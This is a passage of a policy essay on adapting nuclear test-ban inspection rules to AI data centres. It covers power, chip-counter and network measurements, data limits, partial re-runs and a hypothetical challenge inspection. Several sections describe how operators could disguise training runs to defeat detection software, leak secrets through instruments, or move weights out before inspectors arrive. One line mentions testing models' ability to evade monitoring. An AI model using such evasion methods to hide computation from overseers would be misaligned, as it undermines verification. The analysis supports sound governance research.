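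### What an exercise cannot test

The people who play the host in these exercises want inspections to work. Many are experts sent by governments to help develop the system, and the organisers train them for the part. They have no weapons programme to protect and face no penalty if the inspectors succeed. They can act out a refusal, but how often they do so depends on the scenario and their instructions. Exercises therefore can't show how often real hosts would refuse, which a real Council would need to know to judge what a refusal meant.

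The planners also have to make sure there is something to find. Summers and Bramnik explain that the scenario should prompt the team to use a wide range of techniques. The planners prepare "injects", scripted events that can speed up, disrupt or otherwise steer the inspectors' work so that the exercise meets its objectives. That is sensible when 250 people have only six weeks in the desert. A real violator would welcome the chance to shut the team out on the third day and keep it from learning anything more, but in an exercise that would waste most of the money.

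In the CTBTO's announcement of the Namibia exercise, the director of the inspection division said the exercise would demonstrate current capabilities, highlight areas for improvement and reinforce the "robustness and readiness" of the system. These aims also suggest that the CTBTO is less likely to design an exercise that its inspectors will probably lose, although the list from Kazakhstan shows that it does look honestly for faults in its own procedures.

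There have also been only three large exercises. Even if the inspectors had found the right place in all three, their true success rate could be as low as 37 per cent, because a team with that rate would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding every time. The exercises differed in terrain, equipment and rules, so they were not repeated trials of the same task.

A tougher exercise would have an independent team hide the evidence, with the sole aim of beating the inspectors within the treaty's rules. That team could choose its own restricted-access sites, delay wherever the Protocol allowed and offer alternatives designed to reveal nothing. Some rounds would contain no nuclear test, and the inspectors would not know which. The evaluators could then count missed tests and false accusations separately. Much of this could take place on a map, with simulated gas and aftershock data, so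 the CTBTO could run it dozens of times between large field exercises.

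## What instruments could be limited to measuring in an AI data centre

A spectrometer can hide most of what it records because the treaty's members only need to know whether a nuclear explosion has taken place, and they have a list of 17 isotopes that help to answer that question. Inspectors of AI data centres have no equivalent list of things to measure.

Two papers on AI treaties use the test-ban treaty as a general example of inspection. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites its on-site inspections, including the 1,000-square-kilometre limit, as a precedent for visits to data centres. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes its challenge inspections, sensors and sampling. Neither discussion compares the isotopes measured under the treaty with signals from computers, and the researchers who have measured those signals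 do not mention the treaty.

### What inspectors might want to know

An AI data centre contains thousands of specialised chips. During training, they repeatedly adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. During inference, they run a finished model to answer requests. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would prohibit large-scale training but permit inference. Inspectors might therefore have three separate questions:

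- How many AI chips are present, and of what type?
- Is a large training run under way?
- Is the workload that the operator declared the one the chips are running?

A treaty that capped only the number of chips would need an answer to only the first of these. The last is the hardest to answer, because the declared job and the hidden one could both be training runs.

Instruments inside a known data centre cannot answer some questions. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, point out that states would also have to check for hidden data centres. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) adds the question of what the trained AIs can do, which somebody would have to answer by testing them.

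### The secrets, and how much data could carry them

The model's weights are probably the operator's most valuable secret, since anyone who copies them has the model. The algorithms used to train it are also valuable and may fit on a few pages. Customers' requests can contain medical or commercial information. A state may also want to conceal military use, even the fact that a cluster became busy the night before an operation.

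Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the political feasibility of AI agreements can depend on whether states can verify them. Harack (2026) is optimistic in *AI Verification* that new tools could make this verification possible without exposing state or company secrets.

One protection is to limit how much data an instrument can send out, as Baker and colleagues suggest. Suppose a model has a trillion two-byte weights, or 2 terabytes in all, and each instrument uses two bytes per reading. The table gives the shortest time each instrument would take to output 2 terabytes.

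| Instrument | Readings per second | Time to output 2 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Power meter for the whole facility | 2 | About 16,000 years |
| Nine counters on each of 10,000 chips | 90,000 | About 4 months |
| Fast current probe on one chip | 10 million | About 28 hours |
| The same probe, keeping one reading in 256 | 39,000 | About 10 months |

Stealing the weights this way would take much longer in practice, because most of the readings are unrelated to them. But a data limit protects only large secrets. Somebody could send a 32-byte encryption key through the facility meter in eight seconds by varying the power draw to encode it.

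To protect small secrets, states would have to restrict which results an instrument can report as well as the amount of data. They could allow it to report, for example, whether a sampled chip matches the register, whether a training rhythm is present, what share of the electricity the declared jobs don't account for, and whether a re-run reproduces the declared result. A list of such results would be the nearest equivalent to the 17 isotopes, which Working Group B listed instead of gamma-ray energies.

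### Chip identity and count

Inspectors can count racks by eye and check serial numbers to confirm what is in them. A full inventory would also reveal how much computing power the operator has and how it arranges its machines. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests protecting trade secrets by inspecting only randomly chosen chips or racks, to see whether anyone has tampered with remote monitoring equipment.

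A fairly small sample would be enough. If the host had tampered with 5 per cent of the chips, a random check of 60 would miss all of them with a probability of

0.95⁶⁰ = 0.046

or about 5 per cent. If the host had tampered with only 1 per cent, inspectors would need to check about 300 chips to do as well. These figures hardly depend on the size of the data centre, but they do assume that the host has no time to fix the chosen chips before inspectors reach them. The instrument could compare each serial number with a sealed register and report only "match" or "no match".

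A facility's power draw gives a rough check on its total number of chips. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, which holds 72 AI chips, draws between 190 and 230 kilowatts. A facility drawing 100 megawatts could therefore run at most about 31,000 to 38,000 of these chips, and fewer after allowing for the power used by cooling. This check would miss chips that are switched off.

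New START, a US–Russian treaty on nuclear weapons, is a better precedent for counting chips than the test-ban treaty. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* also cites this treaty, which provided for 18 inspections a year. Those inspections concentrated on counting and verifying specific hardware, which is much closer to checking a rack of chips than to searching a desert for signs of a nuclear test.

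### Electrical power

Large training runs usually make a facility's power draw rise and fall in a regular rhythm. In each step, the chips calculate how to adjust the weights, which takes a lot of power, and then exchange their results, which takes less. The cycle repeats about once a second. Inference normally has no such rhythm, because requests arrive irregularly and the mix of work keeps changing.

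Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, searched for this rhythm in simulated readings from a meter on a whole facility's supply. The rhythm drifts, since one slow chip can hold up all the others, so their software follows it over time:

1. It divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames.
2. In each frame, it measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second.
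3. It finds the path through the frames that best follows a strong, slowly changing frequency, with a penalty for each jump.
4. It reports training if the path's average score is above a set threshold.

The path-following software worked much better than a standard test for one fixed frequency. With a drift of 0.1 cycles a second, the software detected all of the training runs, while the fixed-frequency test detected 59 per cent, down from 98 per cent with no drift. At the largest drift in the simulations, the software still detected 96 per cent.

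The study also suggests where a host could set a measurement restriction. The software needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, it detected only a third of the runs. Twenty readings a second gave it almost no advantage over two, so a host could reasonably insist on a slow meter. (A meter that filters out rapid changes before taking its readings would need about 3.4 a second.)

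The threshold allowed false alarms in 1 per cent of five-minute periods. A day has 288 such periods, so a facility with no large training run would set off about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the results over a whole day and set a much stricter threshold. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, this method produced three false alarms.

An alarm shows only that the power has a rhythm like that of training. Large batches of inference can produce a similar rhythm, and the team found that the power-management system on a real chip also caused one. Test-ban inspectors have a similar problem with iodine-131, which can come from a test or from a medical isotope plant. Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a catalogue of each facility's known rhythms, as gravitational-wave researchers do.

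The study's main weakness is that all the facility readings were simulated. The training part of the simulation follows published measurements, but the team built the inference part itself and has not compared it with real data. Some data centres may also smooth their power draw to help the electricity grid, in which case inspectors might need a second meter closer to the chips.

### Measurements closer to the chip

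Measurements taken closer to real chips have produced similar results. The three studies in this table used different recording lengths and tests, so their scores are only roughly comparable.

| Study | What it measured | Result without disguise | Result against the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated facility power | 96–100% of training detected in five minutes | 87% of runs detected within a day |
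| Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* | Current into one real chip | 97% of recordings classified correctly | 48–88% detected in five seconds; at least 98% with an added rule |
| Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* | Nine counters built into real chips | 98.2% classified correctly | 43–87% detected |

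Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI computing, and they tested it on models that were new to it. Training was distinguishable mainly by the moment when the chip updates the weights, which does not happen during inference.

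The probe took 10 million readings a second, but keeping only one in 256 barely affected the results. A host would have good reason to demand the lower rate. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier attacks that used physical signals from computers to recover the design and weights of AI models, and others that reconstructed users' text from how a model divided work among its parts.

Rahman and Tajdari used counters already built into Nvidia chips, so they needed no extra equipment. They recorded power, temperature, memory use, clock speeds and data traffic once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Their software used these readings to judge whether a chip was training a model. On ordinary workloads, it was at least 99.4 per cent accurate even on types of chip it had not encountered. However, it wrongly labelled about 3 per cent of the non-training examples as training. Among 10,000 chips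 that were not training, that would mean around 300 false reports at any moment, so inspectors would need to look for many chips that appeared to be training together.

Rahman and Tajdari call the counters privacy-preserving because they contain no weights, training data or code. That is broadly right, but memory use can give a rough idea of a model's size, and several weeks of activity can show how busy a service is. An instrument could hide both by processing the counters internally and reporting only whether training was likely.

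The bigger problem is that the operator's own software reads the counters and could report false values. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their method needs tamper-resistant hardware to protect and sign the readings on their way to the inspector. A current probe avoids this because the inspectors own it, but they would have to install it right beside the chips, where it could pick up the most secrets.

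### Heat

Almost all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat, so measuring the heat would help inspectors check that the operator had not run a second cable around the power meter. The draft superintelligence treaty lists thermal emissions, power draw and network bandwidth as things that could provide "some clues" from the perimeter.

Inspectors could learn much less about what the chips are doing from heat, because cooling systems respond slowly. If a cooling loop takes a minute to respond, a once-a-second variation in power shrinks by a factor of nearly 400 before it appears in the water temperature. The training rhythm would then be very hard to detect.

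This makes heat a good signal for a host to offer. A temperature and flow reading averaged over an hour would show roughly how heavily the site was being used, but reveal almost nothing about individual jobs. It could still expose a surge in military activity. None of the three workload studies measured heat at the edge of a building, so the accuracy of such a check is unknown.

### Network traffic between chips

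Chips that train a model together exchange updates constantly, while chips answering separate requests communicate much less. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, devices that would record a random sample of the data passing between servers or individual chips. Analysts could then compare the sample with the traffic the declared workload should produce.

Network traffic could leak more than any other signal that inspectors could collect from outside the chips, because it can include pieces of the model, its training data and users' requests. A host could ask for a tap that counts the bytes sent between each pair of servers and never stores their contents. Those counts would probably be enough to recognise many large training runs, but not to show that a declared training run was the real one. For that, the tap would have to keep some of the contents and pass them to a secure computer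 for comparison.

Baker and colleagues list both the taps and the analysis as unsolved research problems. The closest measured result is from Rahman and Tajdari, who used counters rather than taps. They detected at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training spread over several chips, even when the type of disguise was new to the software. They attribute this partly to the communication that such training requires. Their largest machines had only eight chips, a tiny fraction of the number in a real cluster.

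The draft superintelligence treaty also suggests limiting the speed of connections between chips so that inference works but training does not. As a rough illustration, suppose each training step sends a two-byte update for each of a trillion weights. At a gigabyte a second, that takes 33 minutes, when the step should take about one second. A page of text would get through almost instantly. Inspectors could then check the cables and settings without recording any traffic. The limit would need regular review, because better training methods may need less communication.

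### Samples of computation for re-running

To check whether a declared workload is the real one, inspectors could repeat part of it. Baker and colleagues call this partial re-execution. For a training run, it might work like this:

1. The operator records the code and data it says it is using and saves copies of the weights at regular intervals.
2. The inspectors choose a random interval.
3. A secure computer loads the weights from the start of the interval and repeats the declared training steps.
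4. It compares the result with the weights that the operator saved at the end.

Large computations can vary slightly from run to run, so the results may not match exactly, and the two sides have to agree on how much difference to allow. An operator might also prepare code or data that makes a false history look reproducible. Baker and colleagues say that more tests are needed to catch this, and list it among the unsolved research problems.

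Re-running a computation exposes everything the host wants to protect, because the secure computer needs the weights, code and data. Baker and colleagues therefore propose a cluster that both sides secure. The inspectors would provide and control the hardware, and the host would control what information leaves the room. The only output could be "reproduced" or "not reproduced". Using the cluster would resemble analysing a soil sample on site while the host watches, except that a computer can completely erase its copy of the material.

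A successful re-run shows that the declared job could have produced the declared result, but it does not show what else the chips were doing. Baker and colleagues would combine re-runs with power measurements to check whether the declared jobs account for all the computing done.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose something similar for companies. Each company would log every job with its user, chip type, time, model and data. It would publish the share of computing in each category, such as serving customers or research, along with its methods, possible errors and descriptions of randomly chosen projects. An outside auditor would check the disclosure. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown in AI development, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even if companies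 tried to cheat.

In a 100-megawatt data centre, 6 per cent of the power could still hide a lot of computing, because it would run around 2,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. If each did 2 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a plausible but illustrative figure, they could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in 29 days and one of 10²⁶ in 289 days.

### Fission products do not change, but training does

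A data centre operator has much more control over what training looks like than a state has over the traces of a nuclear test. A state can muffle an explosion, but it cannot choose which isotopes fission produces or how fast they decay. The rhythm of training depends on the model, the chips and how the operator divides up the work. An ordinary software improvement can change it, even if nobody is trying to hide anything.

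Rahman and Tajdari point out that training on a text takes about three times as much computation as running inference on it. An inspector who measures only energy use therefore cannot tell training on one book from inference on three.

Disguises can also be expensive. In one experiment, the strongest disguise that Kimpson and colleagues found needed 93 per cent more computing to train a model equally well. The extra expense might deter a company that has to compete on cost, but a state that badly wanted the model could decide to pay. The experiment used a model with only 30 million weights, so the percentage could be quite different for a very large model.

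Rahman and Tajdari invented new ways to disguise training over five rounds to test how quickly detection software goes out of date. Against the most effective disguise, software from the previous round detected only 6 per cent of the training. After they retrained the software on examples of that disguise, it detected all of the training. Software like this would need frequent updates, whereas a list of isotopes can remain valid for decades, and the host would have to trust each new version of the software.

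Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from inference. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks and the developer then adjusts its weights according to how well it did. The attempts are inference, so a power meter's readings might not look like training for much of a training run.

### Computation may leave no trace

A test-ban inspector who starts measuring nine days after the request can still find about 90 per cent of the zirconium-95 that was present when the request arrived, but a power meter installed in a data centre on that ninth day would record nothing of a training run that had ended the day before. The heat from the run would have dissipated, and other work would have overwritten the data in the chips' memory.

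After a training run, the trained model may remain, but the operator can move it to another country or delete it. Logs also remain if the operator has kept them unaltered. The electricity company's records may be more useful because the operator does not hold them. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, training often keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months, so on an hourly scale it looks like a steady industrial load. Demand for inference varies more. A long flat stretch in the hourly records could therefore suggest a past training run, although a busy inference service could look much the same.

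The instruments would have to be in place before a violation to provide reliable evidence of it. The draft superintelligence treaty provides for this through continuous on-site verification of chip use at declared data centres. It compares the arrangement to nuclear safeguards, which use more than 23,000 seals to keep track of material and equipment.

Permanent instruments increase the risk for an innocent host. A test-ban inspection can last no more than 130 days, but a meter that stays for years would record how the site responds to every product launch and military crisis. A host could reasonably demand stricter limits on what a permanent meter reports, such as one yes-or-no result a day.

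### What counts as a dangerous training run keeps changing

The amount of training that produces a dangerous AI model changes over time, unlike the 662 keV peak of caesium-137. Governments have often tried to define that amount as a number of operations. For example, a US executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations.

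That figure already misses many of the strongest models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published data on how the company trains its Claude models. Most of those released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum user worried that this was bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power, and another user replied that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

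Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, drew a similar lesson for regulators. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he warned a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs could miss capable models, and said Anthropic had been proposing 10²⁵ since June. A lower threshold makes it easier to hide a training run that exceeds it. In the 100-megawatt example, a developer would have to conceal 2,000 chips for one month to reach 10²⁵ FLOPs, compared with nine or ten months to reach 10²⁶.

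Measuring the model instead of the computing does not completely solve the problem. One candidate is pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it to set limits, partly because it does not reflect later reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, according to Radar Digital, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index.

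The rate at which loss falls can also change suddenly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Radar Digital notes that the models' measured capabilities did not accelerate to match. A limit based on loss could therefore become much too strict or too loose within a year.

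Anthropic proposes combining several measures, including tests of what finished models can do and how well they can evade monitoring. Inspectors could run these tests on a secure computer and see only the results. But states would have to keep revising the tests and pass marks as AI improved, whereas the half-life of zirconium-95, used in test-ban inspections, doesn't change.

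## Equipment and access rules for AI facility inspections

Most detailed proposals for AI treaties include inspectors, but they cover in much less detail what a host could refuse to show them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, of which seven would put inspectors in data centres and six would allow challenge inspections of suspicious sites. The comparison covers only technical feasibility and omits the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems that managed access is meant to handle.

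The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* provides for permanent monitoring and challenge inspections. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site before training began.

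Members could also request up to 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. The draft's Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own data centres, whereas a country facing a test-ban inspection has no such veto.

The test-ban rules suit challenge inspections best, because the team visits once to look for evidence of a particular event. A hypothetical case shows which of the rules would still work in a data centre.

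### The request and the first 24 hours

Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁵ operations, and its negotiators started from the test-ban rules. A company in one member state runs a data centre with three halls of 4,000 AI chips each. It serves the public from Halls 1 and 2 and rents Hall 3 to the country's defence ministry. Another member obtains electricity records showing that the site drew a steady extra 12 megawatts, about what one hall needs, for 16 days last month. If each chip performs an illustrative 2 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, Hall 3 could have completed 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations in that time.

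The state hosts the inspection, but the company holds most of the evidence, so the state needs a law that lets it open private buildings to foreign inspectors. Without such a law, the company could fight the inspection in court while the evidence disappeared. The draft superintelligence treaty cites a US precedent, the 1998 act that made American companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

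Data centres abroad would be even harder to inspect. A test-ban member must try to arrange access for inspectors to its military bases in countries outside the treaty. According to the US analysis published by FAS, the negotiators generally did not think this duty covered private companies' facilities. If an AI treaty had the same gap, a company could train a banned model in a non-member country, and the company's home government would have no duty to try to arrange access for inspectors.

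The test-ban timetable allows up to nine days between the request and the first measurement, which is far too slow for a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a 100-gigabit link as typical at the edge of a data centre. One such link could carry a 2-terabyte model out of the site in under three minutes. The draft superintelligence treaty gives the host 24 hours to open the site. During that time, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave, but the treaty does not mention network cables.

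The notice of inspection should therefore order the host to preserve logs, code and saved copies of models immediately. Inspectors could not enforce that order from another country, but they could detect a breach if the right equipment was already in place. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that sits on every link between a data centre and the outside world and computes a hash of everything that passes. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data, but does not reveal the data.

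Inspectors keep the hashes, and can later pick any of them and require the operator, which keeps the data, to send the matching data to a secure computer. An operator that has deleted the data cannot comply. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. The device monitors only outside links, so it would not stop a banned training run, but the resulting model would be hard to get out unnoticed if someone also guarded the building against hidden connections.

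The two sides also have to settle who the inspectors are. Test-ban members can reject individual inspectors in advance, but not after receiving notice of an inspection. The draft superintelligence treaty requires both the host and the requesting state to approve the team. Unless they approve it beforehand, an argument over names could use up the first day. An AI host would have good reason to be choosy, because many of the people who understand large training runs work for its competitors and would remember any training code they read during the inspection.

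### Checking the equipment

A team inspecting one building would need far less than the 65 tonnes of equipment that test-ban inspectors rehearsed moving in 2012. A few hours should be enough to compare serial numbers, papers and seals.

Seals would reassure this host less, though. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and others that concluded no single technique can adequately certify a chip against a highly capable adversary. For example, the adversary could alter the chip's circuits at the factory, and no software update would repair them. A test-ban host can at least keep a suspect spectrometer away from its secrets, but a probe attached to an AI chip has to work right beside the secrets it might leak.

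Letting the host watch what an instrument sends out may be easier than proving what is inside it. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, a passive splitter gives the host a copy of every bit that goes to the inspectors, so the host can confirm that they receive only hashes. Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Splitting a power meter's output cable could likewise let the host see what the meter sends to the inspectors.

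Suppose the inspectors in the invented case have brought a current probe whose firmware somebody updated last week. The probe's type is on the approved list, but its certificate is for the previous firmware version, so the host exercises its right to exclude the probe. The inspectors could offer to reinstall the certified version or ask to borrow a probe of the same type from the host.

A list adopted by all parties would still work for types of equipment, such as cameras, meters and serial-number readers. Software versions would be better left to certification, as with a test-ban spectrometer, because they change faster than a conference could amend the list. The draft superintelligence treaty has no equipment list. Its technical body would choose and update the verification methods, subject to an American or Chinese veto. The body's head could immediately change some limits, including the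 size of permitted training runs, for 30 days, but this power does not cover instruments.

If an AI treaty had an equipment list, it could specify what each type of instrument may measure and report, and the technical body could certify each software version against that description. Security fixes could then be made without a vote, though adding a new kind of output would still require one.

This matters most for equipment that stays at the facility. A power meter updated monthly would go through 60 versions in five years. The host should be able to test each version before it is installed, but only within a deadline. Without a deadline, the host could leave a known flaw unfixed by never finishing the test.

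Permanent equipment stays in the host's building when the inspectors leave, so the inspectors also need protection from tampering. Baker and colleagues suggest cameras that reveal tampering and that inspectors check in person, like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency already relies on more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors, according to the draft superintelligence treaty.

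### Entering the building

The test-ban rule that defers entry to buildings could keep inspectors outside an AI facility for four weeks, although almost everything they need to see is indoors. Starting with less intrusive work, as the rule intends, is still a good idea. In a data centre, the stages could depend on how close inspectors get to the computing. On the first day they might walk through the halls, count racks, read electricity meters and seal copies of the logs. Attaching probes to chips or re-running old jobs could wait for a review after three days.

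Baker and colleagues also recommend checking a data centre's design for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. Inspectors who already had a verified floor plan could notice a missing corridor on their first walk-through.

In Halls 1 and 2, most disputes should be manageable:

| What the inspectors want | Why the host objects | What they could ask for instead |
|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers of all 8,000 chips | A full inventory shows how the company arranges its machines | A random sample, reported only as "match" or "no match" |
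| Photographs of the racks | Pictures may show unreleased equipment | Pictures by the host's camera operator, with disputed ones under joint seal |
| The complete job logs | Logs identify customers | Logs with codes in place of names, checked against earlier hashes |
| Fast current readings from chips | The readings might reveal a model's design | A slower probe that reports only whether the chip is training |
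| The code for a declared training job | The code is a trade secret | A partial re-run on a jointly secured computer at the site |

### Closing Hall 3

The host declares Hall 3 a restricted-access site because of the ministry's work. Under the test-ban limits, the host could close the whole data centre to inspectors, because a single restricted-access site can cover 4 square kilometres, many times the data centre's area.

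A limit for data centres should count chips. Copying the test-ban treaty's 5 per cent share would exempt 600 of the site's 12,000 chips, which could complete a banned run in about 96 days. It would be safer to work backwards from the ban. If inspectors could check the exempt chips only once a year, the largest safe number would be

10²⁵ / (2 × 10¹⁵ × 31.5 million seconds) ≈ 160 chips

or a little over two racks. The treaty would also need a national total, as the test-ban treaty has for land, because a state could link exempt rooms in several buildings. The number would have to fall as chips became faster.

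Suppose, however, that the negotiators missed this problem and the host may close all of Hall 3. The inspectors can still work at its boundary, a wall crossed by a limited number of cables and pipes. In a test-ban inspection in open country, gas may seep out anywhere and gamma rays fade with distance. At Hall 3, the inspectors could measure all the electricity entering the hall by metering every supply cable from outside. They would know the total very accurately but have only indirect clues about what the chips were doing with it.

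Inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles worked under a similar restriction. At the gates of former missile factories, they could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, large vehicles as they left, but they could not enter the factories. These checks worked because missiles are too big to move without a large vehicle. They would not detect someone leaving an AI facility with a trained model on a storage drive in a briefcase.

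The boundary meter has another weakness in this case. The inspectors have just installed it, and they want to know about last month.

### What the host could offer instead

The host first offers a video tour. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates walkthroughs directed by a remote auditor as relatively established and of medium effectiveness. But it proposes them for confirming where chips are, and nobody disputes that Hall 3 contains 4,000 chips.

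The inspectors ask for the hall's records from the 16 days. The ministry says the hall was running a finished model for its analysts, and it will not let foreigners read the analysts' questions. Re-running part of the work on a jointly secured computer could help. The inspectors would choose random hours, and the ministry's own staff would load the records. The computer would show only whether the new answers matched the recorded ones and whether the work accounted for the computing the chips did in those hours.

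The ministry might not have to open all its records. Suppose it accounts for 12 of the 16 days and withholds the records for four that it considers especially sensitive. In four days, Hall 3 could do at most 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations, just over a quarter of the banned amount. The ministry would have shown that Hall 3 did not do the whole run in those 16 days, without revealing its most sensitive work. The inspectors would still have to consider whether the operator had done the rest in another hall or another country.

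This solution depends on technology that is not ready. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often substitute for technical methods that do not yet exist. A host that invokes managed access instead offers a technical method to avoid giving physical access, which is of little use to inspectors if the method doesn't work. An AI treaty should therefore list tested alternatives to physical access, which the test-ban treaty does not do.

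### If the host still refuses

The host of a test-ban inspection can give a final refusal, and the inspection may end without answering its main question. The draft superintelligence treaty has a stricter rule for declared data centres. If the available methods cannot give enough assurance that chips are complying, the operator must switch the chips off, and inspectors or approved instruments must confirm that they stay off.

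The host could keep Hall 3 closed to inspectors, but at an illustrative five dollars per chip per hour, it would lose $480,000 a day in income while 4,000 chips sat idle. Inspectors at a suspected nuclear test site cannot ask for a comparable shutdown, because the explosion is already over.

A rule requiring chips to be switched off during an inspection would stop a training run in progress, but would not show whether one had finished the month before. It could also tempt a state to request inspections to hurt a competitor. It would be worth keeping the test-ban penalties for frivolous requests and adding compensation for the operator.

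A defence ministry might refuse to switch off its computers even if the treaty required it. The draft tries to avoid this confrontation by allowing more automated monitoring and less physical access at sensitive facilities. It acknowledges that other countries might see such differences as unfair. This arrangement would also appeal most to the governments best able to hide a military training run.

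### What the inspectors take home

Requiring inspectors to return irrelevant material does little to protect data, so it is safer to keep the data from leaving at all. The draft superintelligence treaty bars inspectors from removing data or storage devices from facilities where they supervise training. Under the same rule, the team in the invented case would leave with only a report of a few agreed results: the sampled chips matched the register, 12 days of Hall 3's work passed the checks, and the host withheld four days.

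A host would also care who reads the inspection report. Under the draft, challenge inspectors must pass on only relevant information, but the technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. A data centre owner in France or India would therefore depend on the inspectors to leave out anything irrelevant. Such an owner would be better protected if the host could see a draft of the report and identify unrelated secrets, as in test-ban practice.

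### Objections to AI inspections

One objection is that inspectors would have nothing objective to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms control relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against agreed standards, and finds no comparable way to detect harmful AI behaviour before it occurs. This is a serious problem for a treaty that bans dangerous capabilities, but less so for one that limits the size of training runs, because chips and electricity are physical. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a similar argument that Mauricio Baker made in 2023, that verification might be manageable if it focused on hardware.

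*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers physical inspections possible now, but warns that they need a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also cites an auditing scheme whose strictest level combines short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample hardware and constant monitoring for deception. The scheme's designers say that level is not yet feasible.

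*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes inspecting only the largest clusters to keep the work manageable. It also gives a reason for patience, since the IAEA took 13 years from its founding to agree on a model for comprehensive inspections.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden data centres to fail before the monitoring of known ones does. They estimate that satellites can reliably find facilities above 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 10,000 H100s would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about three days. Good access rules would not help inspectors who did not know which building to visit. This is probably the strongest objection, and it gets stronger as developers learn to train capable models with less computing.

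The draft superintelligence treaty concedes that verification might leak sensitive information and that governments lack the political will to adopt it. It suggests starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### Where diplomacy stands

No government has agreed to anything like the hypothetical inspection. The nearest recent step is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. In the text published by Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise to support testing by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and to build ways to shut down models under their control, including during training. The declaration calls for quick results on verification but sets no deadlines, and it does not mention data centre inspections.

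Six countries and ten companies initially signed the Paris Call, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), and it remains open to others. The Dutch government's version lists nine countries, including Britain and Japan but not the United States or China. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacks teeth (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

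Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", in Xinhua's words (*UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

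A framework agreed within a year could perhaps cover model testing, but agreeing on inspectors' rights would probably take longer, especially without American support. In September, President Trump and a group of technology executives reached an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, as The Brussels Times reported in *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

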